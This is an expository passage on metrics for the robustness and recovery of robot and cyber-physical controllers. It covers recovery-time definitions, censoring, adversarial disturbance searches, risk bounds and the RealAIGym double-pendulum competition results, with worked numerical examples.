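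The same table lists no recovery time for a seventh controller, StableMimic, whose developers published only its success rate within 20 seconds. If both groups had published the share recovered at each moment, readers could have compared the controllers at any time limit.

Recovery time can also be defined using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* for robot arms that assemble parts. The test disturbs the arm by, for example, shifting the gripper by up to 5 millimetres or applying a brief force while the arm inserts a part. The arm recovers when the controller's command first returns to within 1.5 standard deviations of its undisturbed course. Runs that fail within half a second of the disturbance are censored, meaning they leave the analysis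 at that point as if the recording had stopped.

This definition is based on the command rather than the arm, so a controller that did not respond to the shift at all would have a recovery time of zero, even if it then missed the hole. The definition also does not require recovery to last for any minimum time.

| Study | When a run counts as recovered | Treatment of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Heading and velocity within tolerance by the deadline and until the end | Count as failures in the recovery rate |
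| Liu | Tilt stays within 45°, "stable standing" within 10 s | Count as failures in the recovery rate |
| Lee and colleagues | Velocity and body-angle errors below fixed thresholds | Receive a fixed penalty time |
| Lei and colleagues | Shoulder height and orientation near standing for 0.5 s | Do not enter the average time |
| Singh and colleagues | Command back near its undisturbed course | Censored if the failure comes within 0.5 s |

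### Ten pushes

This choice matters, as a small example shows. Two controllers receive the same ten pushes. Controller A recovers from five pushes in 1 second each and from four in 3 seconds each, and falls immediately after the remaining one. Controller B recovers from five pushes in 1 second each and falls immediately after the other five.

| Summary | A | B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
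| Mean time among recoveries | 1.9 s | 1.0 s | B |
| Mean time, each fall counted as 2 s | 1.9 s | 1.5 s | B |
| Mean time, each fall counted as 3 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | Neither |
| Mean time, each fall counted as 10 s | 2.7 s | 5.5 s | A |
| Estimated share recovered within 1 s, falls censored | 56% | 100% | B |
| Share of all pushes recovered within 1 s | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Share of all pushes recovered within 3 s | 90% | 50% | A |

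Leaving out the falls favours B because A's four slow recoveries raise its average, while B's falls, possibly on the same four pushes, don't affect its average. A controller could improve this average by falling whenever recovery would be slow.

With a penalty of P seconds for each fall, A averages (17 + P)/10 and B averages (5 + 5P)/10. A has the lower average only if P is greater than 3. Below that value, a fall adds less to the average than one of A's slow recoveries. A penalty equal to the deadline avoids this problem if every counted recovery meets the deadline. The average is then the mean time the machine spends out of tolerance before the deadline, with a fallen machine counted as out of tolerance throughout. With a 5-second deadline, it is 2.2 seconds for A and 3.0 for B. A longer deadline would widen the gap.

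Ten pushes are too few to show which controller is better. Even if A and B were equally good, a difference as large as nine recoveries versus five would occur by chance about one time in seven.

### Why a fall is not a censored recovery

The usual method for censored data, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, uses only the runs still under observation at each moment. B's five falls leave the analysis immediately. The remaining five runs all recover at 1 second, so the estimated probability of recovery within 1 second is 100%. The calculation is correct but rests on the false assumption that the runs that left would have recovered like those that stayed.

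That assumption is reasonable if a camera fails or the laboratory closes, because neither is related to the robot's balance. It is not reasonable when a fall ends the test, because the fall rules out recovery. Statisticians call such an event a competing outcome. If the controller can stand up again and the test allows it to, a fall only delays recovery, and timing should continue.

With competing outcomes, every push is in one of three states at any moment: recovered, fallen or undecided. If no recordings are lost, the share recovered by time t is the number of recoveries so far divided by the number of pushes. If some are, each moment adds

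(share still undecided) × (recoveries at that moment) / (undecided runs still under observation)

to the share recovered. Suppose the recording of one of A's slow runs stops at 2 seconds. The early fall leaves 90% of pushes undecided. At 1 second, five of the nine remaining runs recover, which adds 0.9 × 5/9, or 50%, and leaves 40% undecided. At 3 seconds all three runs still under observation recover, which adds the other 40%. The total is again 90%. The method assumes that the lost run would have ended like the other three, but it never assumes that a fallen robot would have recovered.

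Singh and colleagues' definition censors failures that come straight after the disturbance, which is when B fails. They also use the median recovery time of uncensored runs, which leaves out failures just as an average over recoveries does. Another rule censors a run when a separate program can't tell which phase of the task the arm is in. This could also bias the result, because a badly disturbed arm is probably harder to classify.

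A plot of the share recovered against time, with the share fallen beside it, contains most of the other summaries and lets readers pick the deadline that matters to them. Lei and colleagues argue that a robot needs to be usable again within the time its task allows, and that a faster return may only add motor wear and danger to people nearby. If a task allows 3 seconds, A's slow recoveries are as good as its fast ones. If it allows 1 second, A and B are equally good at recovering, but B still falls five times as often.

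### Recoveries relative to a baseline

The share recovered also depends on which disturbances the test includes. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, studied cars that have lost control, for example on ice. They trained a controller to race a simulated small-scale car, which taught it to drift, and then trained it further to regain control. Earlier driving studies they cite defined recovery in incompatible ways, such as coming to a stop or keeping the car's sideways slip angle below 1° for 100 time steps.

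Their own definition is based on a stable equilibrium of the car, driving straight ahead with no sideways slip or rotation. A car has recovered when it is close to that state and in its lane, with a slip angle within 4°, rotation within 10° per second, steering within 10°, heading within 5° and a position within 1.1 metres of the centre line. It must also stay within 1.1 metres of the centre line throughout the recovery.

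The definition limits how fast the slip angle and the rotation may be changing, to exclude a car that is merely passing through the recovered state. These limits are very loose, since the slip angle could cross half its allowed range in a single 0.01-second time step and the car would still count as recovered. Requiring the car to stay in the recovered state for half a second, which the definition doesn't do, would be a stronger check.

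The test starts the car in 294 states, which combine seven slip angles, seven rotation speeds, two forward speeds and three headings. The baseline is a simple path-following controller called Stanley, which steers but does not brake, and it recovers from 38 of them. The score is the percentage improvement on that number:

recovery improvement = 100% × (recoveries − 38) / 38

| Controller | Recoveries out of 294 | Share recovered | Recovery improvement |
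|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley baseline | 38 | 12.9% | 0% |
| Model predictive controller | 43 | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Racing controller adapted to recovery | 109 | 37.1% | 186.8% |
| Hypothetical perfect controller | 294 | 100% | 673.7% |

The best controller recovers from 109 of the 294 states and still fails in 185, so an improvement of 186.8% does not mean that the problem is nearly solved. The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. Against a baseline with 76 recoveries, the same 109 would be an improvement of only 43%.

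When a tester adds disturbances that defeat every controller, the plain share falls, as the grid score does, but the improvement over Stanley stays the same. Ilie and colleagues widened the range of starting states until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones, so 100% may be physically impossible. They say their measures are useful for comparing controllers but have no meaning on their own.

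The study also reports which states each controller recovers from. The adapted racing controller recovers from 37 of the 38 states that Stanley recovers from, and from 72 of the 256 that Stanley does not. Its net gain of 71 therefore consists of 72 recoveries gained and one lost.

Ilie and colleagues compare recovery times only on the states that Stanley can handle, because recoveries from harder states take longer and would raise the average of a controller that manages them. On these easier states, the adapted controller took 0.35 seconds on average to recover and Stanley took 0.79. If A and B recovered quickly from the same five pushes in the earlier example, this method would give both an average of 1 second, removing B's misleading advantage. But the comparison covers only disturbances that the weaker controller can survive, so it has to appear with the number of recoveries.

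### Recoverability and durability

A quick return is of limited use if the machine soon goes off course again. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore measure two times. Recoverability concerns how soon a violated requirement holds again, and durability concerns how long it then continues to hold. The tester sets a deadline α for the return and a minimum duration β, and each recovery gets a pair of scores:

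(α − time to return, time the requirement then holds − β)

The two measures of recovery are both positive if the machine returns sooner and stays on course longer than required. The time to return runs until the machine first meets the requirement, even if it soon fails to meet it again. If the machine never returns, the rest of the run counts as its time to return, and its time back on course is zero.

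A control loop with delayed measurements, run with two different gains K, shows the effect of scoring only the first return. In a 30-step run, the error must return below 0.1 within 15 steps and stay there for at least 5. Each result is a pair of numbers, where the first is the deadline minus the time of the first return and the second is the duration of that return minus the 5-step minimum. With K = 0.7, the error first returns at step 3 but stays below 0.1 for only one step, so the pair is (12, −4). With K = 0.4, it returns at step 7 and stays there, which gives (8, 18). The loop with K = 0.7 fails even though it settles before the deadline, because only its first return counts.

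The formulation ranks such pairs first by how many of the two conditions each run satisfies. The loop with K = 0.4 satisfies both, so it ranks higher, although its first return is slower. If two runs satisfy the same number of conditions, one ranks higher only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Some pairs therefore remain unranked, such as (2, 5) and (3, 3), because the first has more durability and the second has more recoverability.

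If the two numbers are simply added, (2, 5) scores higher than (3, 3), by 7 to 6. If each second of earlier return counts as much as three seconds of durability, (3, 3) scores higher, by 12 to 11. The ranking changes when a second of earlier return is worth more than two seconds of durability, and the tester cannot determine the right exchange rate from the recording of a run.

In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that has left its lane. Sharp steering brings it back quickly, but the car may overshoot and leave on the other side. Gentle steering takes longer but keeps the car in its lane afterwards. With oncoming traffic, sharp steering may be worth the risk of overshooting, while on an empty road gentle steering is probably better. Their control software calculates every option that no other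 option beats on both how quickly the system recovers and how long the recovery lasts, then chooses one according to a preference the user has set.

Durability is also censored, because the measured time on course cannot exceed the length of the recording. The loop with K = 0.4 scored 18 only because the run ended at step 30, and in a run of 100 steps it would score 88. The 2022 formulation treats the end of the recording as the end of the compliant period. In one of its case studies, a simulated delivery drone never broke its height limit in a 130-second flight, yet its worst-case pair was (4, −4), with the deadline and minimum duration both set to 4 seconds. This happened because the calculation checks every moment of the flight, including the last, when the drone had no time left in which to comply. A tester can avoid this by ending the check β seconds before the recording ends, and by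 reporting any duration cut short by the end of the run as "at least" that long.

### Robustness and resilience in a power grid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies a similar distinction to a learned controller that keeps power lines from overloading. The paper uses "robustness" for how well the controller maintains its performance under disturbance and "resilience" for how it recovers after its performance drops. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not explain how to measure robustness.

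Their robustness measures include the total reward lost, the number of decisions that change, and the number of steps before the grid fails. For resilience, they compare the rewards over time with and without disturbance. They measure the area between the two curves, the time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward (degradation), and the time from that low point to the highest later reward (restoration). They also measure how closely the state of the grid resembles its undisturbed state, and how long that similarity takes to recover.

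The tests ran 35 episodes on a small simulated grid, each lasting up to 8,064 five-minute steps. The disturbances changed only the measurements that reached the controller. One program introduced random errors, while another had learned which false measurements would do the most harm and when.

| Measure | Random errors, 20% chance of a new one per step | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before grid failure, compared with no disturbance | About 95% | Below 30% |
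| Mean restoration time, reward | 527 steps | 518 steps |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Mean restoration time, similarity of grid state | 331 steps | 1,057 steps |

The learned attacker is far more harmful by the robustness measure. But when recovery is measured by reward, the controller seems to recover from it slightly faster and to have fewer drops. The slower recovery is visible only in the similarity of the grid's state.

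Part of the explanation may be that a grid failure ends the episode. It is a competing outcome, like a fall, and a controller that fails early has less time to have further drops or long restorations. Tjhay and colleagues report the number of steps before failure as a robustness measure, so a reader who looks only at the resilience results would miss the failures.

Restoration time also differs from the time taken to return within a tolerance. It runs from the reward's lowest point to its later highest point, so it exists even if performance never returns to normal. If the reward returns to normal 10 steps after its lowest point but peaks 400 steps after it, the restoration time is 400. The researchers also report the highest reward reached, which helps to show whether the recovery was complete, but not when it happened. The disturbances continue throughout the episode, so these times are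 not comparable with recovery times after a single push.

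## Searches for the worst disturbance

A search for harmful disturbances uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbance, whereas in a sweep the tester fixes every disturbance before the first run. The search keeps disturbances within a stated size limit and continues until the controller fails or no runs remain. The learned attacker in the power-grid tests came from such a search.

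The two-gain loop shows how much a sweep can miss. Suppose K = 0.7, measurements arrive one step late, and the push is at most 1 at every step. A constant push of 1 drives the error to a peak of about 3.0, and pushes of 1 in a random direction at each step produce a typical error of about 2.0. But if the push reverses every four steps, in time with the loop's own oscillation, the error approaches 5.9. A short calculation gives the worst sequence for this loop, but a tester has to search for it when a neural network controls a robot.

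### One search, step by step

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for disturbances that make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall. Their simplest target was a small network that walks forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second in simulation. The search trains a second network, the adversary:

1. The researchers define failure as a fall or a collision of the robot's body.
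2. They set the limits. The adversary may push the body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each of two axes, and may change the push at every control step.
3. During an episode, the adversary receives the same sensor readings as the controller and outputs a push.
4. The adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up. It earns points when the body tilts or shakes, or when the joints exceed their torque limits, so it can make progress before it has caused any falls.
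5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adversary to raise its score, and the loop returns to step 3. The controller stays the same throughout.

Many other adversaries try to minimise the controller's reward. A walking robot's reward mostly measures how closely it follows the commanded speed, so such an adversary can succeed by slowing the robot down without making it fall. This is why the score in step 4 counts falls.

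The first adversary could push the robot to only one side, and it made the robot fall. The researchers trained the controller further against those pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The new adversary still made the robot fall, mostly with pushes toward the side unavailable to the first. A tester who reran only the original attack could have missed this weakness.

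They also attacked a much stronger controller, which had walked through tunnels and caves in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition. A sequence of small disturbances could destabilise it even on flat ground.

### Black-box tests and trained adversaries

Black-box tests can run the system without access to the controller's code or weights. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, presents one such method, falsification, as a lightweight alternative to exhaustive proof for large industrial systems. A typical falsifier proposes an input signal, runs the system and calculates the run's specification robustness. An optimiser then proposes signals that should score lower, until one scores below zero.

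Other black-box tests are used to find the conditions in which the engineers' model stops being accurate. In *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues tested a drone, an electric motor in five configurations and a light aircraft, all with conventional controllers. They varied the frequency and amplitude of the input and measured how far the response departed from that of a linear loop. For example, they pushed actuators to their limits, where a larger command no longer has a larger effect.

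*Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024) presents an automated search for such inputs, designed to avoid trivial failures. The search checks relations between runs. For example, doubling the input to a linear loop should double the response, so a tester can detect a departure from linearity without knowing the correct response in advance. These tests complement a certified bound because they can reveal when the model behind the bound no longer applies.

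A black-box search often describes a disturbance with a few numbers, such as the time, direction and size of a push, which anyone can use to replay it. A trained adversary reacts to the robot at every step, so it can time an attack for when a foot is about to land. *Keep on Going* (2025) encourages such timing by limiting the number of steps at which a humanoid's adversary can attack and penalizing it for each one used. Without that limit, many of the adversary's attacks come when the robot is stable.

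The drawback of a trained adversary is the computation needed to train it. Nie and colleagues point out that finding the worst adversary for a fixed controller is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the controller as part of the environment.

A tester who has the network's weights can use a cheaper attack. The simplest one in the library by Mohan and colleagues changes each observation once:

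altered observation = observation + ε × sign(slope of the controller's loss)

Here ε is the size limit, and the slope gives which way to move each reading to increase the loss. A stronger version takes ten smaller steps. Both versions attack only the controller's current decision, without searching for a sequence of disturbances that leads to a fall.

### Cost relative to disturbance

Adversaries are also useful in training, but an adversary that only maximises the controller's cost has every reason to push as hard as it can. The controller may then face disturbances too violent to learn from. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change what the adversary maximises:

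ratio = accumulated cost / accumulated squared disturbance

Suppose the adversary's pushes have a total squared size of 4 and cause a cost of 10, for a ratio of 2.5. Harder pushes raise the squared size to 6 and the cost to 14, so the ratio falls to 2.33. This change increases the reward of an ordinary adversary, which is based on cost alone, but reduces the reward of the new one, which is based on the ratio. A larger disturbance raises the ratio only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared size.

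The method takes the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. The adversary's update is then the relative growth in cost minus the relative growth in squared disturbance. The controller's update still points toward lower cost, as in ordinary adversarial training, so the new ratio affects the controller only by changing the disturbances the controller faces.

Lee and Lee trained controllers for two simulated pendulums on carts, with 20 training runs per method. For the tests, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. At a force of 4, their controllers let the double pendulum fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, which is above the adversary's training limit of 5, it fell in 78% of episodes with their controllers and 87% to 100% with the others.

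Training with random forces gave only some of the ratio method's benefit. At a force of 2, controllers trained with random forces had an average cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the ratio method. On the easier single pendulum, the ratio method had no clear advantage, and its cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for standard training.

Lee and Lee state that their tests are not worst-case evaluations, because they did not choose the constant force to defeat a particular controller. Unlike the disturbance gain, their ratio describes one controller against one adversary, so a low value guarantees nothing about other disturbances.

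### Robustness to a different disturbance

The same pendulum controllers had trained only against forces, but they also coped with most changes in mass. They had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, their cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) found a larger failure of robustness to carry over from one kind of disturbance to another. Korkmaz compared ordinary video game policies with policies trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to each pixel. The test images were altered in ways that require no knowledge of the policy, such as changing the brightness or rotating the picture slightly. Over a range of brightness shifts, the policy trained to resist pixel changes lost almost all of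 its score, while the ordinary one lost very little.

The claim is based on tests that varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. A separate comparison at fixed strengths gave mixed results. In the game BankHeist, blurring lowered the ordinary policy's score by 98%, but lowered the score of one of the two adversarially trained policies by only 0.3%. Most other changes reduced nearly every policy's score to almost nothing, so they could not show which policy was more robust.

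In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a real robot that follows a person, using a neural network to steer it from laser distance readings. They trained versions of the network with increasingly strict guarantees against driving forward into an obstacle. The standard version completed all seven test scenarios, while the versions with guarantees completed five, four and none. The guarantees did prevent a dangerous error: an attack on the standard network's readings could make it output a command to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

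A second network recognized the operator's hand gestures from camera images. It made 2 errors with standard training, 2 after training against changes of one brightness step per pixel, and 18 after training against changes of two steps. With only seven scenarios, the difference between five and seven successes could be due to chance, but the losses under the strictest training are too large for chance to explain.

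Later work partly supports this conclusion and partly weakens it. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 models with newer training techniques. In simulated driving, standard training still gave the best results overall, and no adversarially trained model could handle autumn or night scenes. On gesture images, however, the largest model trained with the newest technique reached 88.9% accuracy on new images, compared with 85.9% after standard training, and classified 89.7% of validation images correctly under attack. The best standard model was more accurate on new images, at 94.1%, but had almost no resistance to attack.

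Adversarial training has done better on walking robots. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under constant pushes stayed up for an average of 9.71 seconds with adversarial training and 8.48 seconds without it. Without the training, its success rate dropped to 12% under the strongest noise in its commands, while the adversarially trained version handled such noise significantly better. These results concern forces and commands, so they do not refute the findings on images. The pendulum controllers' tolerance of new masses shows that robustness sometimes carries over, but testers have to measure whether it does.

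### When a search finds nothing

Anyone with the simulator can replay a failure that a search finds. If the search finds none, the controller may be robust, but a weak optimiser, a small search budget or the wrong class of disturbance would give the same high score.

An optimiser can settle on a disturbance that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst. For this reason, Lechner and colleagues note that gradient searches give no true worst-case guarantee. A search can also optimise against the wrong system. Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last few observations protected controllers well across 192 combinations of attack and defence. But the attack formula uses the slope of the controller without the averaging, so an attack designed for both together might do more harm.

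If one disturbance in 100,000 causes a failure, a random search of 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of finding one. A guided search can be much faster, but only if the score worsens as the search approaches the failure, so it has little to follow when a controller stands firmly until it suddenly falls. Testers should therefore report the number of runs and restarts, and plot the lowest score found against the number of runs. If the score was still falling at the end, a longer search would probably have found something worse.

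Even a perfect optimiser cannot find a failure outside the class of disturbances it is allowed to search. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, the attacks on ANYmal succeeded when they combined several kinds of disturbance but failed when they used only one. A tester who tried pushes and false readings separately could have recorded a high score on each test for a controller that falls when both occur together.

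It is useful to test the search on a controller with a known weakness. The second attack on ANYmal served as such a test, because the researchers had trained the controller against pushes to one side only, and the new adversary found the weakness on the other side. If a search misses a known weakness, its failure to find one in another controller should not count as evidence that there is none.

The lowest score from a search is an optimistic estimate of the true worst case, because a better search can only lower it. A certified bound is a pessimistic estimate. If a search finds a margin of 0.3 and a proof guarantees at least 0.1, the true worst margin is between 0.1 and 0.3.

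### Are the disturbances plausible?

Worst-case tests are useful because serious failures may be too rare for random tests to find. A successful search gives engineers a specific failure to study and repair, and the mildest disturbance that causes a failure indicates how much margin the controller has. Engineers can also search without estimating how often each disturbance occurs. This matters for new machines without service records, and for machines that an attacker could disturb deliberately, because the disturbance's frequency in nature is then irrelevant.

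The worst sequence that a search finds may never occur in practice. The reversing push in the two-gain example must be timed precisely to the loop's oscillation, and a gust of wind would match it only by chance. Attacks on camera images often assume that the attacker knows the network and can alter every frame as it arrives. Adversaries for walking robots tend to jump between their maximum positive and negative values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

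Shi and colleagues restrict the search. They rule out forces such as 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot, limit how fast disturbances can change, and leave out joint sensor errors because these are negligible with modern sensors. They also penalise large weights in the adversary's network, which makes its output change more smoothly as the robot's state changes. The resulting disturbances look more like recorded errors and can still make the robot fall.

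Each restriction also removes disturbances that might have caused a failure, so a controller's score can improve simply because the tester tightened the limits. Limits based on recorded errors are easier to defend than limits chosen after seeing the results.

### Worst cases, tail averages and failure probability

When testers know how often disturbances occur, they can also estimate the probability of failure or average the worst few per cent of outcomes. This average is called conditional value at risk. Value at risk is the loss that a given share of runs, such as 95%, does not exceed.

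Suppose two cars each drive 100 episodes with randomly drawn gusts, and the tester records how close each car comes to the lane edge, or how far it goes past it, in each episode. Car A stays at least 0.4 metres inside the lane in 97 episodes and goes up to 0.1 metres outside in three. Car B stays at least 0.4 metres inside in 99 episodes and goes up to 1.5 metres outside in one. The tester then runs a separate search for the worst sequence of gusts.

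| Measure | Car A | Car B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes outside the lane | 3% | 1% | B |
| Distance that 95% of episodes reach | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | Neither |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | A |
| Worst distance found by the search | −2.0 m | −1.6 m | B |

The failure rate counts a 10-centimetre excursion and a 1.5-metre one equally. The tail average reflects their size, but here it includes successful episodes and is positive for both cars, so it can hide a failure. Both measures depend on how the tester draws the gusts, and here they rest on only a few failures. The search result depends instead on the limits and the budget, and it doesn't show how often such an excursion would happen.

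An operator with good wind records can estimate next year's accidents better from the failure rate and the tail average than from the search result. The search result is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which sequence of gusts the steering cannot handle.

### Bounding the risk gap

A risk measured in one simulator may be too low for a system with different noise or physics. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) bound the increase in risk between the two systems, which they call the risk verification gap. They calculate risk by reversing the sign of each run's specification robustness, so a positive risk means a violation, and then taking the tail average.

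Suppose the nominal and disturbed systems start in the same state with the same random inputs, and their states never differ by more than Δ. A run's margin is its smallest distance from the forbidden region. If no state moves by more than Δ, that distance cannot shrink by more than Δ. The same holds for every run, so

risk of disturbed system ≤ risk of nominal system + Δ

In the two-gain example with K = 0.7, an extra push of at most 0.1 per step changes the error by at most 0.2 without delay and 0.59 with delay. If the worst 5% of nominal runs have an average margin of 1, the push can lower that average to no less than 0.8 without delay and 0.41 with delay.

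For a neural controller, Δ is harder to find. One calculation uses limits on how strongly each component can amplify a difference, but the result can grow at every step and soon become too large to be useful. Another method runs pairs of simulations and replaces Δ with the tail average of their largest differences. This works for tail averages because the tail average of a sum is never more than the sum of the tail averages. Value at risk does not always have this property.

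Cleaveland and colleagues tested six controllers that steer a one-tenth-scale racing car using laser distance readings, under two conditions. In the reference condition, 5 of the 21 laser readings failed in each run. In the other condition, a neural network trained on real data imitated the sensor's errors. The table gives averages over the worst 10% of runs for three of the controllers.

| Quantity | Controller 1 | Controller 5 | Controller 6 |
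|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with failed readings | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Largest difference between paired runs | 2.20 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Upper bound on risk with imitated errors | 2.35 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Measured risk with imitated errors | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The bounds hold but are 14 to 17 times the measured risks. They do identify controllers 5 and 6 as the two least risky of the six.

A ranking of controllers is guaranteed to hold after the change only if their nominal risks differ by at least 2Δ. In the simulator used for training, all six controllers had negative risks, and controller 1 had the lowest. With the imitated sensor errors, all six risks were positive, and controller 1 had the second highest. The original risks differed by at most 0.05, too little for the theory to guarantee their order. In a second study, with an underwater vehicle, controllers that were riskier in a simple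 model were also riskier in a detailed simulator.

Estimating the gap from paired runs requires data from the disturbed system, but a tester with that data could measure the disturbed system's risk directly. Both runs in a pair must also use exactly the same random inputs, which is possible with two simulators but usually not with a simulator and a real machine.

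## Trials on physical hardware

Hardware trials test a controller against a real machine's friction, sensor errors and delays, including any that a simulator leaves out. But people have to set up and reset each trial, so a controller that has run thousands of simulated episodes may get only ten real ones. In the RealAIGym competitions, several teams' controllers went through the same simulated disturbances and then the same trials on one machine, so the results show how far simulated and hardware performance can differ.

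### The double-pendulum task

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) runs the competitions with a double pendulum. The 2024 edition used an arm with two links, 20 and 30 centimetres long, connected by a joint called the elbow and hanging from a fixed joint called the shoulder. The controller has to swing the arm up from rest and balance it upright, mainly with one motor, which is at the elbow in the acrobot version and at the shoulder in the pendubot version. The motion is chaotic, so a small error in the simulator's physics can soon lead to a large error in the predicted path.

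*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 competition. Teams first developed controllers in simulation. The four best then got remote access to the real pendulum and could later adjust their controllers at the conference. All four used reinforcement learning. HistorySAC, AR-EAPO and EvolSAC learned by trial and error in a simulator, while MC-PILCO learned a model of the pendulum from recorded data and optimised its controller inside that model.

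The simulated robustness score averages the success rates under six kinds of disturbance. The organisers raise the severity of five of them in 21 steps. These five are changes to the pendulum's physical parameters, made one at a time, noise in the velocity readings, noise in the motor torque, a slower motor response, and delayed measurements. Wiebe and colleagues define the slower response as torque that moves only a fraction of the way toward its commanded value at each time step. The sixth test adds 50 different random sequences of torque disturbances.

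Each controller had ten 10-second trials on hardware. DFKI applied four bell-shaped torque pulses per trial, two at each joint, with peaks of 0.5 to 0.75 newton-metres. The teams did not know when the pulses would come. The pattern changed from trial to trial but was the same for every controller. A trial succeeded if the tip of the arm was at least 45 centimetres (90% of the arm's full reach) above the shoulder at the end. A trial could therefore succeed even if the arm fell after a pulse, provided the controller swung it up again in time.

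The table combines the simulated success rates that DFKI published for the acrobot with the hardware results.

| Acrobot test | HistorySAC | AR-EAPO | EvolSAC | MC-PILCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed physical parameters | 58% | 68% | 65% | 9% |
| Noise in velocity readings | 24% | 29% | 24% | 10% |
| Noise in motor torque | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Slow motor response | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
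| Delayed measurements | 90% | 76% | 48% | 5% |
| Random torque disturbances | 78% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Simulated robustness score | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Successful hardware trials | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

MC-PILCO had by far the lowest simulated score, but it was the only controller that never failed on the real acrobot. The controller with the highest score succeeded once. Weighting the six parts of the score differently would not have moved MC-PILCO out of last place, because it came last on every part, including the random torque disturbances, which most resemble the hardware test.

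Simulation and hardware results agreed better on the pendubot than on the acrobot. AR-EAPO had the highest simulated score, 0.91, and succeeded in all ten hardware trials. EvolSAC scored 0.79 and succeeded in two trials, HistorySAC scored 0.77 and succeeded in seven, and MC-PILCO scored 0.61 and succeeded in all ten. The rank correlation between simulated robustness and the competition's average hardware score is 0.2 for the pendubot and −0.4 for the acrobot. With only four controllers, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

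### Why the acrobot ranking reversed

MC-PILCO's simulation and hardware results come from two different controllers. For the simulation phase, its team trained it only on data from the nominal pendulum, without the changes used in the robustness tests. For the hardware phase, they trained it again on 30 to 40 seconds of data from the real machine and added disturbances drawn from the known distribution of the competition's pulses. The timing of each pulse was unknown, but the controller had trained on pulses of the same kind. Wiebe and colleagues attribute the poor simulated score to the method's dependence on an accurate model, which it could learn on hardware because the real pendulum stayed the same.

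Without MC-PILCO, the remaining three controllers have a rank correlation of 0.5 on both versions of the task, so most of the reversal depends on MC-PILCO, which was retrained. HistorySAC still drops from the top simulated score to one success. Its team used 15 seconds of real data to correct their simulator's parameters, so its hardware controller may also have differed from the one that scored 0.75. AR-EAPO gives the cleanest comparison because it needed no hardware data for training, and it did well in both settings.

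EvolSAC had two successes on the pendubot and none on the acrobot. Its team could not attend the conference, so nobody fine-tuned its controller on site, whereas the other teams could fine-tune theirs. The results may reflect this lack of fine-tuning as much as the training method.

The official hardware score rewards fast, smooth swing-ups that use little energy, so it also measures something other than robustness. A failed trial scores zero. MC-PILCO won the acrobot track with an average of 0.359 to AR-EAPO's 0.343, but in successful trials alone, AR-EAPO averaged 0.43 and MC-PILCO 0.36. AR-EAPO would have placed first with one more success at its average score for successful trials, so the success counts are a better guide to robustness than the official ranking.

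Scores for controllers with the same name may not be comparable if they come from different tests. DFKI lists an MC-PILCO controller at 0.595 on an earlier leaderboard with five kinds of disturbance. The 2024 MC-PILCO controller averages 0.19 on the same five, so the added sixth test did not cause the drop. Either the controller or the severity of the tests had changed.

### The 2025 competition

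The 2025 edition used the same measure in simulation and on hardware, which removed one of these confounds. Under the rules in DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025*, each run lasts 60 seconds and is scored by the share of that time the arm spends upright. At up to 15 random moments, the organisers switch off the controller and put the arm in a random state, from which the controller has to swing it up again.

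The rankings in simulation and on the real system still differed. The table compares the simulated acrobot scores from DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* with the averages from DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results*.

| Controller | Simulated score | Hardware score |
|---|---|---|
| AR-EAPO | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| VIMPPI | 0.648 | 0.364 |
| Acados MPC | 0.630 | 0.755 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.307 | 0.566 |

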